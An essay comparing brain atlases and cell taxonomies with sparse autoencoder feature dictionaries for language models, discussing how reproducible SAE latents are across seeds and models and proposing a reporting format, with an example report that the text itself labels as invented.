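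This makes disagreements about names much less harmful, because readers can see which regions an author means. But the same overlap score can describe different relationships between maps. A new map that lies entirely inside a network three times its size has a Dice overlap of 2 × 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.5, and could be a subdivision of that network. A map that shares half its area with a network of equal size also has an overlap of 0.5, but it crosses the network's border. High overlaps with several atlases are also not independent confirmations, because many atlases come from similar scans of people at rest.

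### What exists for network features

Interpretability researchers already share large sets of trained SAEs. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 SAEs for the layers of its Gemma 2 models. Together they have more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Also in 2024, Zhengfu He and colleagues released Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models and uses Matryoshka training. Other researchers can use these suites to study the same latents without training their own SAEs.

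Neuronpedia, a website founded by Johnny Lin, has a page for each of many of these latents. Each page shows passages that activate the latent, usually includes an automatic description, and often lets readers test how changing the latent affects the model's output. The page's address specifies the model, the SAE and the latent's number, so a paper can cite an exact latent, much as it can cite a group in a numbered version of the basal ganglia taxonomy.

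A suite of SAEs is still a different kind of reference from the basal ganglia taxonomy. BICAN's researchers compared clusters from three species, discarded some and combined the rest into groups. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope publish the dictionaries as training produced them. If someone retrains an SAE with another seed, its latents get new numbers, so even a latent that reappears can have a different address. The address of a latent that does not reappear identifies a result from only one training run.

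In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with 96 dictionaries, an average latent had about a 75% chance of having a match in another run. If an argument depends on ten such latents and they reappear independently, all ten will reappear only about 6% of the time. The latents that people write about may be more stable than average, but a reader can't be sure without knowing each one's probability of reappearing.

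The shared vocabulary for latents is also limited. The usual labelling method follows one that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. One language model describes what activates a unit, and another tests the description by using it to predict when the unit is active. The descriptions are free text, so two runs may give the same latent different labels, such as "legal citations" and "references to court cases", or give different latents the same label. The descriptions also mostly cover which inputs activate a latent, whereas the Petilla terms cover several kinds of property and keep them separate. An equivalent vocabulary for latents would at least distinguish the inputs that activate a latent from its effect on the output, because Arad and colleagues found that few latents score highly on both.

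Researchers have several procedures for matching latents but little agreement about them. Some compare the directions of two latents, others compare the text on which the latents fire, and they set different thresholds. In 2024, Nikita Balagansky and colleagues extended matching to different layers of one model, using only the SAEs' parameters. The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, avoids matching after training. It learns a single dictionary for several layers or models at once, so each latent has a direction in all of them.

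Building the alignment into the method can create errors, as with the cross-species taxonomy. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that the standard way of training crosscoders could make a latent look specific to one of two models even when both represented the concept. The sparsity penalty caused this because it can push a latent's direction in one model to zero. Changing the training method greatly reduced the problem.

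Interpretability most clearly lacks an equivalent of the mapping evaluations, with a published score for how reliably each latent in a widely used dictionary can be found again. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for one layer of GPT-2, and Lim and colleagues' predictor might make it practical for larger models. Gerasimov and colleagues also came closest to making a reference set when they built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across several SAEs. Those SAEs shared one design and differed only in their random seeds, so pooling them is more like combining repeated analyses of one dataset than results from several laboratories.

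### When a standard becomes an assumed fact

In 1988, Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published an atlas, based on one woman's brain, that surgeons and imaging researchers could use to specify locations. They marked Brodmann's areas on it by comparing the brain's surface with Brodmann's drawings, without examining its cells. Software later converted any coordinate in the atlas into a Brodmann area number, which made an estimate by eye look like a measurement of the tissue, and many imaging papers reported these numbers. Each step was reasonable, and Talairach and Tournoux knew that the borders were approximate, but the software's output did not indicate this.

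The basal ganglia atlas could become hard to revise in a similar way, because each new use makes the taxonomy more valuable and its borders harder to change. Peter Strick, a neurobiologist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that it was like the parts list in a kit and that "so much" would be built on top of it. Some of that work has begun. According to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*, researchers have more than 400 genetic switches for targeting cell types in the basal ganglia, and are adding the atlas's groups to the Cell Ontology, a vocabulary that many other databases use.

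Matching new cells to an existing atlas can hide the need to revise it. If every laboratory labels its cells with the same 61 groups, those groups will turn up in every new dataset, whether or not a fresh analysis would have found them. The overview compares the atlas to a reference genome, but the groups depend on a clustering threshold, unlike the order of letters in DNA. It also acknowledges that a cell atlas has to represent continuous variation as well as discrete types, and calls the atlas "a living reference system". Version numbers and public data make it possible to revise the atlas, but it will take several revisions to see whether the groups change when the evidence requires it.

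Waiting for certainty also causes problems. Without a reference, laboratories give the same cells different names and cannot easily tell whether their findings conflict. A widely used standard also gives people something specific to criticise. Chanin and colleagues could check hundreds of SAEs for feature absorption because other researchers had already made them public. Results from a few SAEs of their own would have been much less convincing.

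The risk is greatest when people share a name without the evidence for it. On a public page, the Gemma 2 2B latent that misses "short" would probably be described as "words that start with S", and people could use it for years without noticing the exception.

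## How network features differ from cells and cortical areas

The basal ganglia atlas and Gemma Scope are both public reference sets, but the atlas sorts cells, which exist before any analysis. A biologist who doubts one of its 61 groups can cluster the same cells another way or record how similar cells fire. The closest equivalent in a network is the activation vector at a single token, which also exists beforehand. But an SAE describes each vector as a sum rather than sorting the vectors into groups, and the parts of that sum exist only relative to its dictionary.

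Some tests for cell types therefore have no direct equivalent for latents. The mosaic test requires individual cells with positions in tissue, and a latent has no members whose spacing could be measured. The lesson about repeating an analysis still applies, because researchers can run two SAEs on the same tokens and compare which latents are active.

### A sum instead of a partition

Each cell in the 2018 mouse taxonomy has one of 133 labels, whereas an SAE that picks 64 of 16,384 latents for each token can describe it with about 10¹⁸⁰ different combinations, even ignoring the latents' strengths. Latents also depend on one another more than clusters do, because the SAE adds them together to represent a token. Moving the border between two clusters leaves distant clusters unchanged, but if one latent's direction changes, the strengths of the latents that fire with it may have to change too.

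Suppose a dictionary has latents along (1,0) and (0,1). It rebuilds the activation (3,4) with strengths of 3 and 4. Another training run replaces (1,0) with (0.8, 0.6) and leaves the other latent alone. The sum is now

3.75 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.75 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

The strength of the unchanged latent has fallen from 4 to 1.75, although a comparison of directions would count it as perfectly stable.

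Neuroscientists also use descriptions that work as sums. Bijsterbosch, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and future directions for representations of functional brain organization*, contrast hard parcellations, in which each location belongs to one unit, with weighted maps, in which a location can contribute to several. Independent component analysis (ICA) and dictionary learning both produce weighted maps. They describe the brain scan at time t as

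x_t = Σ_k a_k(t) s_k

Here s_k is a map that gives every location a weight, and a_k(t) is the strength of that map at time t. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, with directions d_j in place of the maps and strengths z_j in place of a_k(t). ICA optimizes its maps to be as statistically independent as possible, while an SAE optimizes its directions so that only a few are active at once. Despite this difference, ICA maps resemble latents more than cell types or parcels do.

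Overlap between brain areas may have different causes from overlap between latents. Bijsterbosch and colleagues suggest that the cortex may consist of distinct areas even if overlapping maps fit the scans better, because scans blur activity in space and time. Network activations have no such blur, so overlap between latents must come from the network or the SAE.

Weighted maps also make it harder to say how two brains differ. If patients have a weaker connection between frontal and parietal cortex than healthy people, one method may show a network with a different shape, another a lower correlation between two parcels, and a third a weaker signal. Bijsterbosch and colleagues conclude that several interpretations can be equally valid. Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity when comparing a model before and after further training, since the same change could appear as a stronger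 latent or a slightly rotated one.

### How stable overlapping brain maps are

Many ICA algorithms start from random values and, like SAE training, can settle in different solutions. Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, ran four such algorithms repeatedly on scans of two people. They grouped similar maps from different runs and scored each group with

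I = (average similarity within the group) − (average similarity to other maps)

A score of 1 means perfect repetition. The Infomax algorithm had median scores of 0.98 and 0.995 for the two people, and it recovered every map in every run. COMBI scored 0.92 and 0.98, and many of its maps were missing from some runs. The choice of algorithm therefore affects how well the maps repeat, although these analyses had only 8 and 12 maps.

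Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, used the same score in a much larger study, with scans of 1,084 people and between 2 and 300 maps. They drew a new sample of people, with replacement, 50 times, rather than changing only the starting values. The median score stayed above 0.95 for every number of maps they tested this way. The lowest score for any map was 0.66, when there were 30 maps. The samples shared many people, so new participants would be a harder test.

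The maps did not nest neatly as their number grew. The network for movement and touch was absent from the analyses with two and three maps, then appeared complete with four. With seven maps, one network covered the frontal and parietal control regions on both sides of the brain. With eight, only the right half appeared, and the left half returned with nine. To show that the data had contained the movement network from the start, Wylie and colleagues repeatedly removed the most stable map and reran the two-map analysis. The network appeared after three rounds. This adds to the evidence from the SAE stitching experiments that a unit can be missing from a dictionary but present in the system.

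The largest study, *Identifying canonical and replicable multi-scale intrinsic connectivity networks* (Iraji, Fu and colleagues, 2023), started with scans of more than 100,000 people. The researchers kept the 57,709 people whose scans passed quality checks, split them into random halves 50 times, and analysed each half at eight settings that produced from 25 to 200 maps. From the 900 maps that recurred best, they chose 105 distinct brain networks. Each had an average correlation above 0.8 with its best match in the other runs, and all 105 reappeared in the 42,808 people whose scans had failed the checks. No single setting found all 105 networks; the analysis with 25 maps found 11, and the one with 175 found 58.

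These 105 networks were selected, and each could match any of 900 maps in another run, so the result doesn't mean that a typical map is this stable. Averaging over many people also smooths the maps and makes them more alike. Still, finding the networks again in a separate group with poorer scans is strong evidence that these patterns recur.

Smaller studies can do much worse. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* describes four repetitions in which the correlations between maps from recordings of the brain's magnetic fields and known networks varied widely. *Distinct thalamocortical network dynamics* avoids the inconsistency of ordinary group ICA by using 45 networks that recurred in two datasets of 1,005 and 823 people.

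Describing activity as a sum therefore doesn't make the units unstable. SAEs have a further difficulty because they usually have more latents than the activations have dimensions. Wylie and colleagues reduced their group data to as many dimensions as there were maps, so for a given set of maps, only one set of strengths could reproduce the data. The GPT-2 dictionaries trained with 96 seeds had about 21 latents per dimension, so many combinations of latents can rebuild the same activation.

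An SAE's encoder produces only one of these ways for each input. Using artificial data, Choi and colleagues kept a trained dictionary fixed and recomputed the strengths separately for each input. For a small dictionary that had learned the right directions, this raised the average correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. For a large dictionary with mostly wrong directions, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because recomputing the strengths does not correct the directions.

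### Training as a developmental history

Biologists can base a cell type's definition on its development and evolution, because these explain why its properties occur together. Networks have a history too, and researchers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe developmental interpretability, an emerging approach that uses the training process to infer what a network computes.

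*Crosscoding Through Time (2025)* applies crosscoders to checkpoints of language models. Each latent has one direction per checkpoint, so a researcher can compare how long those directions are. For an early and a late checkpoint, the comparison is

R = ‖d_late‖ / (‖d_early‖ + ‖d_late‖)

If the lengths are 0.1 and 0.9, R is 0.9, which suggests that the latent emerged between the two checkpoints. A value near 0.5 suggests that both checkpoints have it. The method also estimates the latent's effect on the output, since a network may represent something before using it.

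Xuyang Ge and colleagues used crosscoders similarly in 2025. They found that most features began to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex ones appeared later. This is evidence that features have a history, but it comes from latents, which may depend on the crosscoder's random seed, and knowing when a latent appeared doesn't show that it is the right unit of analysis.

Training also lacks the inheritance that makes biological history useful. A dividing cell can pass its active regulators to its daughters, but training adjusts all of a network's weights together to lower one loss, and no latent descends from another. In some networks, the algorithm for a task stays much the same throughout training while the components that carry out its steps change. Training history may therefore be a better basis for defining the algorithm than for defining any one component.

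An interpretability researcher, however, can rerun part of a network's training with one thing changed. To find out what produced a direction for court citations, they could return to a checkpoint from before it appeared and continue training without any court citations. If the direction failed to form in that run but formed in a control run that included them, the researcher would have evidence that the citations helped produce it. As with cells and cortical areas, a shared cause strengthens the case that a feature is a real unit, but researchers can't assume that training supplied such a cause.

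### Complete access to the network

Researchers can record every activation in a network, copy the network, and change any of its weights exactly. This weakens several excuses that are reasonable in neuroscience. A damaged sample can't explain why a latent failed to reappear, and researchers may need only more text to detect a feature that was too rare to find before. Complete access also makes the controls with random weights possible.

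Retraining a network can separate the stability of its learned features from the stability of the decomposition used to find them. Researchers could train a language model five times with different seeds, then train three SAEs on each copy. Agreement between SAEs on one copy would test the decomposition, much like clustering the same cells again. Agreement between copies would also test whether the networks learned the same features, much like sampling other animals. The main seed comparisons for SAEs used only one network at a time, so a high score in them is not evidence that a retrained network would have the same features.

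Access to a system's components does not guarantee that we understand how it works. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers know the hardware a language model runs on and the calculations it performs, yet often fail to predict its abilities. Similarly, researchers mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but He and colleagues note that the map alone could not explain how the worm behaves.

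Exact interventions can also be hard to interpret. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing gets worse at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. Sudden silencing seems to disrupt other circuits that can work without the region once they have adjusted. A related effect occurs in language models, where later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head. The change in output then reflects both the loss of the head and the rest of the network's response.

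### Shared problems of inference

Both examples appear in a paper on what neuroscience and interpretability have in common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the two fields meet the same obstacles when they move from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They start from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five more:

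1. Treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a latent, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role.
4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from the way the parts work together.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of unit.

An experiment on mice shows why the fourth principle matters. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of the mouse's motor cortex are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its previous course. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which an experiment on one side alone could not have shown. Two latents could back each other up in the same way, so that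 removing either one alone would make it look unimportant.

Hu and colleagues cite the unstable latents that share a reproducible subspace as an example of the fifth principle, that an explanation can hold at a higher level even if its parts change. The principle is useful for deciding what to claim, but broader descriptions are also easier to reproduce. The claim that a layer "processes language", for example, would hold after almost any retraining. An explanation therefore needs to meet a requirement besides stability, such as accurately predicting the results of new interventions.

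The paper offers no new experiments and sets no thresholds, so it mainly contributes by separating questions that researchers often conflate. It also supports the analogy at a level where the differences between cells and latents matter less, because we can reasonably ask whether information is present or used in any complex system, whatever its units.

### Whether features outlive a model

Laboratory mice will still have much the same cell types in several decades, so biologists can justify years of work on one atlas. But Google released Gemma 3 less than a year after Gemma 2, and DeepMind trained a new suite of SAEs for it. The Gemma 2 SAEs remain accurate because that model's weights have not changed, but they become less useful as people move to other models. This weakens the case for a lasting consensus atlas of latents unless many features recur from one model to the next.

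Crosscoders seem well suited to measuring recurrence, but they can overstate it. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models (2026)* compares two language models trained separately from scratch, one of which uses only some of its parts for each token. One analysis classed 18,940 latents as shared because their directions had similar lengths in both models. But many of these latents had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, and some had opposite ones.

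The paper treats this as a sign that crosscoders overestimate sharing. That may be right, but perpendicular directions are weak evidence for it, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates. If one model represented Monday along its first axis and the other along its second, the cosine would be 0 even though both represent Monday. A better reason for doubt is that a crosscoder computes a single strength for each latent from both models together. Each latent therefore fires in both models at the same time by construction, so joint firing can't show that they share a feature.

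In 2025, Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues used a stricter design, universal SAEs, for image models. The encoder takes the activations of one model and computes how strongly each latent is active. Those values must then reconstruct the activations of that model and all the others. The researchers found latents for colours, textures, parts of objects and whole objects that worked across models. This result is evidence that the models carry common information, but weaker evidence that they divide it into the same units, because several dictionaries could support the same predictions.

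*One Adapter Pair per Model (2026)* extends the idea of a common dictionary to language models. Adapters translate each model's activations into a shared space, where one SAE with 32,768 latents was trained on activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained for these models and 11% for OLMo, which supplied none of its training data. When reconstructions replaced the real activations, the shared SAE retained 94% to 99% of the improvement over zeroed activations that each model's own SAE achieved.

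This is encouraging for building a reference dictionary that remains useful beyond one model. But the error figures leave out anything the adapters discard before the shared space. The comparison with zeroed activations is also lenient, because zeroing a layer's activations severely damages the model. *SharedSAE (2026)* also aims to build one dictionary for several language models.

None of these results gives a trustworthy percentage of features that recur. Such a count would need a null comparison, like the one *ChronoLens (2026)* uses for a related problem. *ChronoLens* compares text from different periods and languages using crosscoders, and treats them as different only if the real data yield at least twice as many condition-specific latents as a null. A similar rule for shared features could require far more matches between two trained models than between a trained model and a random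 one.

### Feature "lobes"

In an earlier comparison with the brain, researchers adopted the vocabulary of neuroscience before its tests. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) reported in *The Geometry of Concepts* that SAE latents form "lobes", like regions of the brain with different functions. They used one SAE with about 16,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

They ran 50,000 documents through the model and clustered the latents by how often they fired together within the same blocks of 256 tokens, without using the latents' directions. With two clusters, one covered code and mathematics and the other English text. With three, the English cluster mostly split into short messages and dialogue on one side and long scientific papers on the other. Latents in the same cluster also tended to have similar directions.

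Li and colleagues tested this match against two nulls. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled cluster labels, and 74 higher than with random vectors in place of the latents' directions. These results show that some relationship exists, but we can infer little about its strength from them, because with 16,000 latents even a correlation of 0.1 lies almost 13 standard errors from zero.

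A neuroscientist would ask for a harder null. Shuffling labels is like comparing two brain maps as if neighbouring locations were unrelated, which the spin test was designed to avoid. The lobes could also have a simple explanation. Suppose every activation for code contains a common direction c, and each latent i for code learns c plus a perpendicular direction of its own, s_i. If all of these have length one and the s_i are perpendicular to one another, the latents' directions are

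d_i = (c + s_i)/√2

Any two of them then have a cosine of ½, so they would form a tight group even if the network had only one general feature for code. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would help show how much of the pattern comes from the text alone.

The lobes have partial support on other tests. The group for code and mathematics appeared under all five measures of joint firing, which is some evidence that it is stable. But the researchers set the number of lobes by hand, so finding two or three is no evidence of separate groups. They also tested the lobes on only one SAE, and firing and direction are not independent measurements because that SAE learned both. The experiment supports a broad association between what latents respond to and their directions, but it does not establish that the lobes have borders. The group for code deserves a follow-up.

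Li and colleagues call their analogies playful and "not meant to be precise", and they ask whether single latents are the right scale for studying a network. The word "lobe" still implies more than they tested. Brain regions occupy physical space, and long connections between them use energy and material. Two directions in activation space can be far apart without requiring more of either, so this reason for neurons to cluster need not apply to latents.

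### An illustration of a dictionary report

The model, M, and the results in the following example report are invented. The report shows how researchers could publish one dictionary if they adopted the standards that still apply to networks despite their differences from brains.

Some of these standards are already written down. In their checklist for brain maps, Bijsterbosch and colleagues ask authors to justify their preprocessing and number of units, state their assumptions, share the algorithm, and test alternatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* gives a precise matching rule for crosscoders. It uses three seeds, counts a match only if the signed cosine exceeds 0.7, and averages over all six ordered pairs of seeds. The order matters because the share of A's latents that match B can differ from the share of B's that match A.

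| Item | Invented entry for model M |
|---|---|
| Subject | Layer 12 of M, version 1.0, with the average activation subtracted |
| Purpose | Suggesting candidate features in legal text; not a complete list |
| Design | TopK, 16,384 latents, 64 active at once |
| Resolution | In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, 31% carry information missing from this one |
| Matching rule | One-to-one pairs with a signed cosine of at least 0.7 and strengths that correlate at 0.7 or more |
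| Stability | Ten SAEs with different seeds and separate text; 44% of latents return in all nine others and 12% in none |
| Null comparison | Descriptions score 0.82, compared with 0.74 when M has random weights |
| Effects | Removing a latent and its match has similar effects for 38% of pairs, and for under 1% in SAEs trained on noise |
| Continuous features | 25 groups of latents, including months and ages, published as groups |
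| Retrained copies | By firing pattern, 29% of latents have a match in a copy of M trained with another seed |
| Revisions | A table that links each latent to its closest match in the next version |

The description scores in this example would be poor evidence for the dictionary, because a random network scores almost as well. The results for effects are much more useful. The low figure for retrained copies would also suggest that many latents may be specific to this copy of M.

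The report would also have an entry for each latent. Suppose latent 5,210 fires on the names of courts and also appears in all nine other SAEs. Its entry would list "Supreme" as an exception, because another latent fires on that word instead. A lawyer looking for every mention of a court would then know to use both latents.

Latent 11,873 fires on "October". It has a match in all nine other SAEs when compared by direction alone, but in four of them the match fires mainly on "November". The rule about strengths excludes those four, so the entry lists its stability as five out of nine and includes a reference to the group for months.
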